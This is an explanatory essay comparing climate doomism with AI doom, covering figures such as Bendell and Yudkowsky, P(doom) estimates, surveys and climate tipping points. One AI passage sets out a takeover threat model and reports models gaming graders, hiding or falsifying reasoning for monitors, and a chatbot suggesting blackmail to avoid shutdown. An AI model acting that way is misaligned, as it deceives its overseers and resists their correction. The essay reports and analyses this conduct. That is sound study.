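# Climate Collapse Movements and AI Doom Discourse Compared

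## What are climate doomism and AI doom, and who holds them?

Climate doomism is the belief that it is too late to prevent catastrophic climate change or the collapse of society. AI doom is the expectation that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will probably cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Climate doomism gathered followers on blogs in the 2010s and reached a wide public in 2018 and 2019. AI doom goes back to a handful of people in the early 2000s who wrote mostly for one another. By late 2026, a version of the worry had spread among staff at the companies that build the most capable systems. Critics call both groups "doomers", and some climate doomers have adopted the word for themselves.

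Much of the confusion about both beliefs comes from treating three claims as one: that the danger is real, that catastrophe is likely, and that it is too late to prevent it. Each claim needs its own evidence. Someone can believe that warming threatens food supplies and still think civilisation is unlikely to collapse. Someone else can think catastrophe is likely and work hard to prevent it, because a likely outcome may still be avoidable. Only the third claim is fatalistic, since it implies that nothing people do can change the outcome.

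### The climate side, from alarm to acceptance

Alarm about the climate is as old as climate politics. Kemp, in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, recalls that a 1988 conference declaration in Toronto called climate risks "second only to a global nuclear war". In the 2010s, some people who shared this alarm stopped believing that action could solve the problem. The best-known figures now range from those who raise alarm and call for action to those who accept collapse, or even extinction.

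Extinction Rebellion, a protest network that began in Britain in 2018, belongs at the alarm end. Its members believe that society is at risk of collapse, and they want governments to tell the truth about the danger, cut net emissions to zero and hand climate policy to a citizens' assembly. Their demand for an emissions target suggests that they don't think it is too late. Extinction Rebellion's *About* reports that 10,000 people protested in London in 2019 and that the network now has 1,080 local, regional and national groups. Some of its leaders went well beyond the science. Roger Hallam, a co-founder, told the BBC that science predicted the death of six billion people this century. The Scottish scholar McIntosh (2020), in *Denial and Alarmism in the Near-Term Extinction and Collapse Debate*, checked the paper that Hallam had cited for a similar figure and found no such claim in it. Hallam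 overstated how likely catastrophe is, but he still insisted that people could act.

The American journalist David Wallace-Wells is harder to classify. His 2017 magazine article "The Uninhabitable Earth", and the 2019 book of the same name, collected the worst things that warming might do. *After Revelatory Environmentalism*, an essay from the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours technological answers to environmental problems, places him among the prophets of apocalypse, as a writer whose many "maybes" add up to a feeling of certainty. That is a fair complaint about the book's effect, but it fits his stated views less well. In WBUR's *Journalist David Wallace-Wells on climate change and climate hope* (2022), he declined to predict an uninhabitable Earth and said he now expected two to three degrees Celsius of warming, rather than the four or five he had once feared, though he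 was still alarmed. He wants faster cuts in emissions and a great deal of building to cope with the heat and floods that will come anyway.

The novelist Jonathan Franzen goes beyond alarm into doomism proper. In his *New Yorker* essay *What If We Stopped Pretending?*, Franzen (2019) argued that the world would not keep warming below two degrees and should stop pretending otherwise. His reasons were largely political and psychological. He imagined different scenarios, considered what people would put up with, and found none in which they met the target. But he was not a fatalist. He still wanted emissions cut, because half measures would reduce the damage and delay the worst of it, and he wanted money and effort reserved for disaster relief, fair elections and saving particular places.

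Jem Bendell, then a professor of sustainability leadership at the University of Cumbria in England, went further. In *Deep Adaptation* (Bendell, 2018), he started from the premise that a near-term collapse of society was inevitable and asked how people should live with it. An academic journal had turned the paper down, so he put it online, and by his own account readers downloaded it more than a million times in a year and a half. A movement formed around it. In the paper's 2020 revision, he described the movement's members as people who think collapse is "either likely, inevitable or already unfolding". Those beliefs are quite different, since someone who thinks collapse is only likely still has a reason to try to stop it.

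Most members were not scientists or professional campaigners. BBC's *The 'climate doomers' preparing for society to fall apart*, from early 2020, followed a mother of three in Sheffield who was learning to grow her own food, and a former chemicals engineer who had moved from Bedfordshire to a small Scottish town because he thought it would be safer. Almost 10,000 people had joined the movement's Facebook group by then. Grist, an American environmental magazine, has since reported that the Hungarian branch alone has more than 25,000 members on Facebook and meets in 16 places.

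Guy McPherson, a retired ecologist from the University of Arizona, is at the far end of climate doomism. In 2018 he predicted that no humans would be left by 2026. His circle was always small. Seattle Weekly's *Human Extinction Support Groups Offer Solace to Those Who Think We're Doomed* describes a monthly meeting in Tacoma that drew between seven and 70 people, who spent half the time on growing food and the other half consoling one another. Vice's *The climate change stoics* describes a private Facebook group with hundreds of members, whose estimates of the time remaining ranged from a few weeks to three generations. McIntosh points out that the sourcing in this group of doomists was nearly circular, because Bendell drew on McPherson and the blog Arctic News, and McPherson also drew on Arctic News.

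The scale classifies opinions better than it classifies people. Bendell wrote for readers who would accept collapse, but he told Grist he was surprised when some of them quit their jobs to join Extinction Rebellion and demand carbon cuts. Membership figures also don't show how widespread the belief is. Grist mentions a 2021 survey in which half of the young people asked, across several countries, believed that humanity was doomed. The philosopher Levy, in *Dreaming of the End of the World*, gives a reason to treat such answers cautiously. In a 2012 poll, one in seven people worldwide reported believing that the end was near, but hardly anyone acted accordingly.

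The physical danger behind climate doomism is well understood in outline. Carbon dioxide and methane let sunlight through but absorb part of the heat the ground gives off, so the surface warms. Warmer air carries more water vapour, which makes downpours heavier, and it also dries soil faster between rains. The sea rises as oceans expand and ice melts. These changes cause failed harvests, heat too severe for outdoor work, and floods in coastal cities. If several exporting regions lose their crops in one year, food prices climb even in countries that had normal weather. Rich states can usually pay for repairs and imports, but poor or badly governed ones may not manage to, which leaves their institutions weaker when the next shock comes.

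Collapse theories depend on that last step, which climate models do not settle. Bendell has conceded that his conviction came partly from his instincts about how societies would respond. Other researchers take the question seriously without sharing his answer. In a paper on worst cases that Fortune (2022) covered, one group would not rule out "worldwide societal collapse or even eventual human extinction". Their claim is only about what is possible, and is much weaker than McPherson's.

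### The AI side, from a research institute to the laboratories

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. He at first wanted to speed up the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Within a few years he came to think that such a system would be lethal unless someone first solved alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. MIRI worked on the mathematics of that problem for most of two decades, then lost confidence that the research would succeed in time and turned mainly to warning the public. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the argument to a wider academic audience with *Superintelligence* in 2014.

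According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade persuading elite institutions to take the risk from AI seriously, which created a supply of trained people for AI companies, universities and government. AI doom had donors and insiders long before it had much of a public following. Climate doomism has no comparable history. It spread to ordinary readers through a self-published paper, a magazine essay and some blogs.

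AI doom had its most respectable moment in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. By signing, they agreed that the danger is real, but not necessarily that catastrophe is likely, since the statement gives no probability.

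Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, do believe that. But their prediction, as in the title of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, depends on someone building superhuman AI, and they propose that nobody build it. The student blogger Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, overlooks this condition and takes Yudkowsky to think that AI will inevitably kill everyone. Many readers have the same impression.

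Protest groups formed in the same years. PauseAI, which started in the Netherlands in 2023, campaigns for an international pause in training the most powerful systems. Stop AI, founded in California in 2024, wants a permanent ban and has blocked the doors of AI companies. Other organisations pay for publicity. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, sponsors popular science videos, and a fellowship in Berkeley has trained video makers, some of them former climate activists, to cover AI's dangers. Research by one allied group, the Seismic Foundation, found that the public ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI, below lost jobs and damaged relationships.

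In 2026 the worry became visible inside the AI laboratories. Stan (2026) reported that July, in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed an open letter. The letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), now has 1,171 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan. They see "a real risk" that AI that automates AI research will outrun human understanding and control. They want the US government to help develop the means to slow such work deliberately, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. In September, Chivers (2026) reported in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* that an Anthropic researcher had resigned, warning that the industry had not absorbed the "civilizational stakes".

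Two months later, more than two dozen sources told Mills (2026), for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Some employees think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Because the sources are anonymous and the number of employees is unspecified, the July letter is better evidence of how widely concern has spread, though it expresses a milder concern. Neither the letter nor the article shows that most laboratory staff expect extinction. Earlier in the year, The Philadelphia Inquirer had reported that most experts in universities and industry saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity as a whole.

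People who expect a superintelligent system to escape control begin with how companies train AI models. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a model scores well on training tasks, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. A model can score well either by doing the task or by finding out how to satisfy the grader, so a good score does not show which aim produced it. People who hold this view also argue that nearly any long-term aim is easier to reach if a system stays switched on and has money and computers. A capable planner therefore has a reason to resist shutdown, and to behave well under testing until resistance would succeed. If it is better than people at hacking, persuasion and research, people may have no way to regain control.

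Researchers have seen parts of the early steps. Mills's sources describe models that cheat to raise their scores, and models that hide their reasoning or write a false account of it for human monitors. In an Anthropic experiment mentioned by the Inquirer, a chatbot suggested that it could resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The final step, a system that people cannot stop, remains an inference. Sceptics answer that doomsday forecasts overrate existing technology and underrate the complexity of the real world. The objection about technology is weaker now that an Anthropic mathematician has used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The objection about complexity still has force, because skill at mathematics is not the same as the power to overcome governments and armies.

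### How the two dangers differ in kind

Warming is a physical process that scientists measure. The Earth was about 1.1 degrees warmer by the early 2020s than in the late nineteenth century, and Grist reports that warming now appears to have crossed 1.5 degrees. Since 1988 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, has had large teams of scientists assess the evidence and state their confidence in each finding. The nearest equivalent for AI is the International AI Safety Report, whose first full edition appeared in January 2025. It draws on test results and incidents, but has no quantity that tracks the danger from AI as temperature tracks warming.

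Climate change and AI risk also differ in how many people cause them. Billions of people burn fuel or buy things made by burning it, so no small group can end the problem, and no single mistake can bring on the worst of it. Only a few firms build the most advanced AI, and in principle a government could inspect them all. A handful of decisions could therefore change the outcome for better or worse. Restraint is still difficult, because *Pacing the Frontier* describes every company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

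Climate harm can also be more or less severe. Franzen called the climate apocalypse "messy", expecting crises to accumulate until civilisation starts to break down, and in that case each fraction of a degree of warming avoided is worthwhile. Yudkowsky and those who agree with him describe a single loss of control that nobody could correct afterwards. Historians can study famines and fallen states for hints about a hotter world. According to Grist, civilisations have usually fallen over decades or centuries. There is no record of people sharing a planet with something much cleverer than they are, so history offers no more reason for reassurance than for dread.

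Climate doomers are mostly outsiders, and leading climate scientists have told them, sometimes rudely, that they are wrong. Michael Mann dismissed Bendell's paper to the BBC as "pseudo-scientific nonsense". A few were kinder, such as the Australian scientist Will Steffen, who thought Bendell might be "ahead of the game". By contrast, some of the people most worried about AI work on the technology themselves. Levy, writing before the events of 2026, thought it too soon to say whether experts who fear AI were responding to good evidence, and he treated personal sacrifice as one sign of sincere belief. By that standard, a researcher who gives up a job at Anthropic is presumably sincere, but could still be wrong. Climate scientists have checked Bendell's statements about Arctic methane against measurements, but Yudkowsky's central prediction can't be checked that way because it concerns a machine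 that does not yet exist.

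## How likely do they say catastrophe is, and where do the numbers come from?

People who worry about AI often state a P(doom), their own subjective probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports estimates ranging from 99%, given by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to effectively zero, given by Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI. Some of that spread is real disagreement, but some arises because people are answering different questions. One person estimates the chance that everyone dies and another the chance that machines take control, over periods that run from a year to a century.

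Climate doomers seldom give a probability. They call collapse inevitable, as Bendell did, or guess how much time is left. Climate scientists do state probabilities, but for warming and its physical effects.

### What the AI figures refer to

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) lists several events that people conflate when they talk about AI and the end of the world. These include the arrival of a system with a given ability, the point when human decisions stop making a difference, a visible takeover, and everyone's death. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes risks by severity. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows recovery, and an existential risk as one that either kills everyone or permanently prevents humanity from reaching its potential. An unremovable dictatorship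 would therefore be existential even if most people survived it.

The best-known recent estimates come from a podcast, two social media posts, a lecture, an interview and a magazine essay. Nate Soares of MIRI gave his on the podcast *The Most Interesting Thing in AI*, when the host asked whether he thought it more likely than not that humans would be gone in ten years (reported in Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted his on X on 9 September 2026 in reply to a colleague's resignation (reproduced in Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*). The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris posted his on X in November (quoted in Wennerberg, 2026, *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*).

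Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, gave a lecture in Toronto that Wells covered in *Driverless* (2026). Patel then interviewed him in *Paul Christiano* (2026). The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving set out his own view in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), published in *Time*.

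| Who | Event | Deadline | Assumption | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | Humanity is gone | 10 years | None stated | Over 50% |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | 10 years | None stated | Over 10% |
| Shlegeris | Misaligned AI ends normal life, through death, enslavement or collateral damage such as a major war | 1 year | None stated | "Maybe 20%" |
| Christiano | AI systems take control from humans | 1 year | None stated | Nearer 10% than 1% |
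| Christiano | AI systems take control from humans | 3 years | Developers go as fast as they can | About a coin flip |
| Irving | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | None stated | None stated | About 50% |

Shlegeris's 20% for one year covers much more than extinction, so it is less alarming than it looks beside Hubinger's 10% for ten years. It would include a war that AI set off and most people survived. MIRI's prediction in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) applies only if superintelligence is built with anything like present methods, while Soares's answer on the podcast also had to allow for the chance that nobody builds it within ten years. He could therefore be almost sure of the conditional prediction and still give a much lower figure for the decade.

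Christiano also told Patel that there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. If a takeover requires superintelligence, and slowing down can only make superintelligence less likely to arrive in that year, then this estimate and his 10% together imply that he thinks superintelligence would have roughly a 30% chance, at least, of leading to a takeover within the year.

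These numbers change as reporters repeat them. Hubinger wrote "more than" 10%. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* kept "more than", but Maxwell's headline dropped it, and her summary added the condition "without proper safeguards", which is not in his post. According to Wells's subtitle, a top researcher predicts that AI will probably kill most of us. Christiano told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, but the most likely of many causes can still have a probability below one half.

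The worst misreporting is in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (Wilkins, 2026), which attributes the "maybe 20 percent" sentence to Christiano. That attribution is almost certainly wrong, because Wennerberg had quoted the same sentence from Shlegeris's post five days earlier, and 20 percent is double the one-year risk that Christiano gave Patel. Wilkins also changed the timeframe of Christiano's coin flip from three years to "the next year or so".

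One person can also give two different estimates. Bensinger and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton as saying that he would tell governments there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, but that he himself thought the risk was more than 50%. Hinton has said that the lower figure allows for the views of colleagues who are less worried. Both figures are honest answers to different questions, and quoting only one can make him sound either cautious or desperate.

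### Surveys and forecasting contests

Surveying many people reduces the influence of any one person's temperament. The largest survey of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research group in California. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues polled 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median answer was a 5% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. They asked a different group how likely the same outcome was to happen because humans could not control advanced AI, and the median answer was 10%. An outcome cannot be likelier from one cause than from all causes combined, so the wording evidently affected the answers. According to Field, roughly 40% of AI Impacts respondents gave catastrophe more than a 10% chance.

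Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, are much less worried. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American nonprofit, had 89 of them debate 80 experts on various threats for several months. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert at 3%, a gap the debate barely narrowed.

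The superforecasters' estimates shouldn't settle the matter, for two reasons. They earned their records on questions that resolve within months or a few years, whereas nobody would survive extinction to score a forecast of it. They also later underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics, by more than the experts did. They could still be right about extinction, since they may doubt that even a highly intelligent AI could kill everybody, but any confidence they based on expecting slow progress is now less justified.

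### What climate scientists put a number on

In IPCC reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. "Unlikely" means at most 33% and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. Authors use these words when they have a quantitative basis, such as measurements, model runs or a formal poll of experts. Otherwise, they state only their confidence, from very low to very high, based on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees.

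The 2021 IPCC report estimates that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would likely warm the planet by 2.5 to 4 degrees Celsius in the long run. It also projects the warming that would follow from several possible emissions paths, including 2.1 to 3.5 degrees by the end of the century on a middle path. It assigns no probabilities to the paths, because they depend on what governments, companies and voters decide. The warming figures are therefore conditional forecasts, and no IPCC report gives a probability that civilisation will collapse.

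In their 2022 paper "Climate Endgame", Luke Kemp and ten colleagues argued that researchers had studied warming of three degrees or more too little, given how likely it was and how much harm it would do. The paper is the source of the line about "eventual human extinction" that Fortune quoted. They proposed a research programme on how heat might cause mass death through famine, extreme weather, conflict and disease, and how one failure might set off others. They defined a global catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of the world's population along with severe disruption of systems such as food supply.

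But they did not estimate how likely that was, so their paper provides no climate P(doom) to cite. Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr and Justin Ritchie replied in the same journal that researchers already rely heavily on implausibly high emissions scenarios, so extreme warming gets too much attention in some fields. Both complaints can be true, because researchers can model extreme warming repeatedly without studying what it would do to governments.

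In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at about 1 in 1,000 from climate change and 1 in 10 from AI. He counted only the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential, so a famine that killed a billion people and left the rest to rebuild would add nothing to the climate figure. His estimates therefore don't support the claim, often based on them, that AI is a hundred times more dangerous overall.

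Ord also warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. If he underestimated the climate risk and overestimated the AI risk by that much, AI would still be about 11 times as dangerous as climate change by his measure. With the opposite errors, it would be 900 times as dangerous. The margin of error is itself Ord's judgement.

### How small differences multiply

Many estimates of AI risk multiply the probabilities of several steps, whether or not they do so openly. A simple version multiplies the probability that somebody builds superintelligence by a given date, the probability that it is misaligned if built, and the probability that catastrophe results if it is misaligned. Someone who answers 0.9 each time gets 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%. Someone who answers 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3 gets 4.5%. The totals differ by a factor of 16, although the two people differ by at most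 a factor of three on any single step.

In a 2021 report on power-seeking AI, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used a longer chain of six steps to estimate the risk of catastrophe by 2070. He gave the steps probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Chains like this can mislead in either direction. Adding steps almost always lowers the answer, since ten steps at 90% multiply to 35%, and a chain leaves out any route to disaster that its author hasn't thought of. The most common mistake is to forget that each probability has to assume the earlier steps have happened. Suppose there is an even chance that alignment is a hard problem. If it is hard, the chance of misalignment is 90%, and so is the chance that misalignment leads to catastrophe. If it is easy, both figures are 10%. Each step averages 50% across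 the two cases, and multiplying those averages gives a risk of 25%. The correct figure is 41%, the average of 81% and 1%, because a misaligned system is a sign that the problem was hard, which makes catastrophe more likely.

The middle step also may not have a yes or no answer. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?* (2026), RohanS, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, put the chance at about 90% that current AI systems try to strike a reasonable balance between what developers and users want in the vast majority of cases. If that is true now, he gave an 80% chance that it would stay true up to early superintelligence. Multiplying the two gives about a 72% chance of AI that behaves well nearly all the time. He still thought the rare exceptions would leave the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. Another researcher, Owen Cotton-Barratt, disagreed with that last claim.

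The same calculation works for the climate, but it has to be done for each level of warming and the results added together. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose there is a 25% chance of more than three degrees of warming and a 10% chance of societal collapse if that happens, which gives 2.5%. The other 75%, with a 1% chance of collapse, adds 0.75%, for a total of 3.25%. Climate models and energy forecasts help a lot in estimating the chance of each level of warming, but very little in estimating the chance of collapse at that level.

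Bendell's position amounts to putting the chance of collapse close to 100% however much the world warms, which makes cutting emissions look pointless as a way to prevent it. Anyone who thinks collapse is much more likely at four degrees of warming than at two has a reason to cut emissions, even if their overall estimate of the risk is high.

### Why experts disagree about AI

Field wanted to learn the reasons for the disagreement. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and 111 replied. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, and about ten worked on AI safety, most of them recruited through a fellowship in Cambridge. Despite the paper's title, in the central questions he asked people how far they agreed with nine statements, not for a probability.

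The answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overblown. Others saw it as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. On a scale from one to five, agreement that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI averaged 1.29 among safety researchers and 2.93 among academics.

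The clusters are less distinct than they sound. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. It is sensible to hold both views, but a single P(doom) figure would not show that someone does.

Field also found that the least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety. He reports that 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that almost any aim gives a system a reason to resist shutdown, and concludes that safety advocates should explain their basic concepts better. That may help, but people who already find the subject frightening are also more likely to read about it, and a one-time survey cannot show whether the worry or the knowledge came first. The group averages are rough because the response rate was 10% and the sample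 included so few safety researchers.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analyzed interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. They used several language models to break each guest's argument into premises and label every premise as a definition, a present fact, a forecast, a claim about causes or a value. Two people checked the results for a sample of thirty speakers. On existential risk, the optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes. They seldom disagreed about present facts, and values mattered much less than in arguments about AI companions.

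LeCun and Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable and describe today's technology in much the same way. But LeCun expects each dangerous use of AI to provoke a countermeasure, much as spam led to spam filters, while Yampolskiy thinks there may be no second chance. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. That comparison doesn't support a figure as high as his 99%, because an outcome can be likely without being guaranteed. Engineers can't guarantee that a bridge will never fall, for example, even though most bridges stay up.

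If the disagreement is about forecasts and causes, evidence should be able to shrink it, but so far it has done so slowly. Koçak and colleagues note that in an earlier project, opposing experts spent months in structured discussion and their views converged little.

### Is a number better than no number?

After Hubinger's post, the software engineer Gold (2026) objected in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that a probability from an Anthropic scientist sounds like an expert measurement but isn't one. Epidemiologists forecasting COVID-19 could draw on earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology, whereas nobody has observed an AI extinction and no field has a record of predicting one. Gold accepts that private probabilities can help people compare and revise their beliefs, but he thinks publishing them is irresponsible because journalists and the public will take them for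 data.

He is right about how the public hears such figures, as what happened to Hubinger's "more than" suggests, but he goes too far in saying that no evidence supports the number. Models that cheat in training and hide their reasoning are evidence that control is difficult. But nobody has a way to get from that evidence to 10% in particular, and 3% or 30% would fit it about as well.

The usual reply is that people who decline to give a number are still making a judgement, but one that is harder to see. Gold himself writes that AI poses "serious risks", and a reader cannot tell whether he means one chance in five or one in five thousand. When Christiano began his lecture by speaking of a "high risk", Wells immediately wanted to know how high. On the climate side, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested how people interpret such words by giving them sentences from IPCC reports.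 Readers took "very likely" to mean well below 90%, but they came closer to the intended meaning when the researchers printed the numerical range beside the words.

A number also lets people weigh effort against risk, but false precision does the most harm in this use. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) says he is far too uncertain to defend a position on the risk, yet he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. He reasons that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be more than eight million. The multiplication is correct, but nobody can tell whether such an institute would lower the risk by 0.1%, by a ten-thousandth of that, or at all. His argument is a good reason to take the subject seriously, but it gives little reason to prefer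 this institute to a malaria charity with measured results.

The IPCC's practice suggests a compromise, which is to give a number only as precisely as the evidence allows and to state the event, deadline and assumptions with it. Christiano came close to this when he told Patel that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". His estimate was rough, but a government might reasonably act differently on 10% than on 1%.

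## What do tipping points and points of no return mean in each case?

An estimate of how likely a catastrophe is doesn't show how much warning people would get or whether they could still stop it once it began. Climate writers usually discuss these questions in terms of tipping points, and AI writers in terms of machines that improve themselves. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a system's own feedbacks carry it to a different state. A point of no return is the moment after which no available action can prevent an outcome. People often treat the two as the same, which makes some situations sound more hopeless than they are.

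### How an ice sheet tips

Greenland's ice is about three kilometres thick at its highest point. Air cools by roughly six degrees Celsius per kilometre of height, so most of the surface lies in air cold enough to preserve it. Snowfall adds ice in the interior, while the edges lose it to melting and icebergs. In a steady climate, the gains and losses balance.

When the climate warms, an ice sheet melts faster and its surface sinks into warmer air, which makes it melt faster still. If the warming is small, this feedback dies away, because the ice retreats from the warmest ground near the coast and settles at a smaller size. Above a threshold level of warming, the ice sheet can't settle at a smaller size and keeps shrinking even if the temperature rises no further.

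Once most of Greenland's ice had gone, cooling the planet to just below the threshold would not bring it back. New snow would fall on low, dark ground and melt every summer, so the air would have to become much colder than it was when the loss began. Physicists call this hysteresis, meaning that at the same temperature Greenland could have a thick ice sheet or almost none, depending on its history.

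An ice sheet melts very slowly even after it passes its tipping point, although the word "tipping" suggests speed. Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues (2022), in *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points*, estimated that Greenland would take about 10,000 years to lose its ice, or 1,000 at the fastest. The meltwater would raise the sea by around seven metres, an average of seven centimetres a century over 10,000 years or seventy centimetres a century over 1,000. Coastal cities could adapt to the slower rise far more easily. Since greater warming melts the ice faster, limiting warming would still be worthwhile after the threshold had been passed.

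Even after the threshold is crossed, the ice may recover if the temperature falls again soon enough, because the surface has to sink a long way before the loss can sustain itself. *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* (2024) is part of mathematical research on how far, and for how long, a system can exceed a threshold and still return. Paul Ritchie and colleagues showed in 2019 that, near the threshold, the permitted excess is inversely proportional to the square of the time spent above it, so a system that stays above for twice as long can exceed the threshold by only a quarter as much. A slow system like an ice sheet therefore gives people more time than a fast one, but they would have to lower the temperature, and ending emissions would probably do little more than stop it rising.

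### Where the thresholds may lie

Armstrong McKay and colleagues reviewed more than 200 papers and identified 16 tipping elements, meaning large parts of the climate system that have a tipping point. They gave a best estimate and a range for each element's threshold, in degrees of global warming since the nineteenth century. Their figures for seven of the elements follow.

| Tipping element | Best estimate | Range | Typical time for the change |
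|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5°C | 0.8–3.0°C | 10,000 years |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5°C | 1.0–3.0°C | 2,000 years |
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.5°C | 1.0–2.0°C | 10 years |
| Abrupt thaw of northern permafrost | 1.5°C | 1.0–2.3°C | 200 years |
| Sinking of cold water in the Labrador Sea | 1.8°C | 1.1–3.8°C | 10 years |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5°C | 2.0–6.0°C | 100 years |
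| Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm water north | 4.0°C | 1.4–8.0°C | 50 years |

When Earth Commission's *Risk of passing multiple climate tipping points escalates above 1.5°C global warming* appeared in 2022, warming stood at about 1.1 degrees, already within the ranges for the first five rows. The paper therefore described the world as "at risk of" passing five tipping points. This is a weaker claim than saying it had passed them, because the threshold more probably lies ahead when warming is at the bottom of a range.

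Evidence since then points to a worse outlook for corals. Corals feed on sugars made by algae living in their tissue. They expel the algae when the water gets too hot, and they starve if the heat lasts. Reefs need years to recover, and marine heatwaves now often return before they have. The Global Tipping Points Report 2025, the work of 160 scientists led by the University of Exeter, lowered the best estimate of the reefs' tipping point to 1.2 degrees of warming, with a range of 1.0 to 1.5. McField, Pearce-Kelly and Roman-Cuesta (2025), in *Warm Water Coral Reef Chapter Q&A*, put current warming at about 1.35 degrees, above the best estimate and most of the range. Tim Lenton of Exeter told The Guardian, in *Planet's 1st Climate Tipping Point Reached, report says*, that the dieback was "already under way".

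The coverage also confused passing a tipping point with being beyond saving. Science Media Centre Spain's *Warm-water coral reefs pass their point of no return* (2025) uses the stronger phrase in its headline, but the article predicts that the reefs will be lost "unless global warming is reversed". If reversing the warming would save them, they haven't reached a point of no return. The headline may still prove right in practice, since no government plans to cool the planet within the decade or so that matters for corals.

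Tipping elements also affect one another. Meltwater from Greenland, for example, could weaken the Atlantic circulation. The Potsdam Institute's *Risk of passing multiple climate tipping points escalates above 1.5°C global warming* reports that such links can lower the threshold of an individual element. *Tipping in an adaptive climate network model* (2025) raises the possibility that a global tipping cascade could push the planet irreversibly into a much warmer "Hothouse Earth". But such studies use simplified equations, and *Basin stability and limit cycles in a conceptual model* (2020) covers only some of the elements and some of the possible links. These models can show that a cascade is conceivable, but they are a poor guide to how likely it is.

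### Why feedback need not run away

Mathematically, the fact that warming causes more warming doesn't mean it must accelerate without end once it passes a certain point, though many climate doomers reason that it does. Franzen, for example, wrote in his *New Yorker* essay that feedback loops would make climate change spin "completely out of control" beyond about two degrees.

If the carbon dioxide in the air doubled and nothing else changed, the planet would warm by about 1.2 degrees. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting snow exposes darker ground. Let f stand for the extra warming that each degree of warming causes directly. If f is 0.6, the first 1.2 degrees cause another 0.72, which cause another 0.43, then 0.26, and so on. Each round is smaller than the one before, and together they add up to exactly 3 degrees. The general formula is:

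**total warming = no-feedback warming ÷ (1 − f)**

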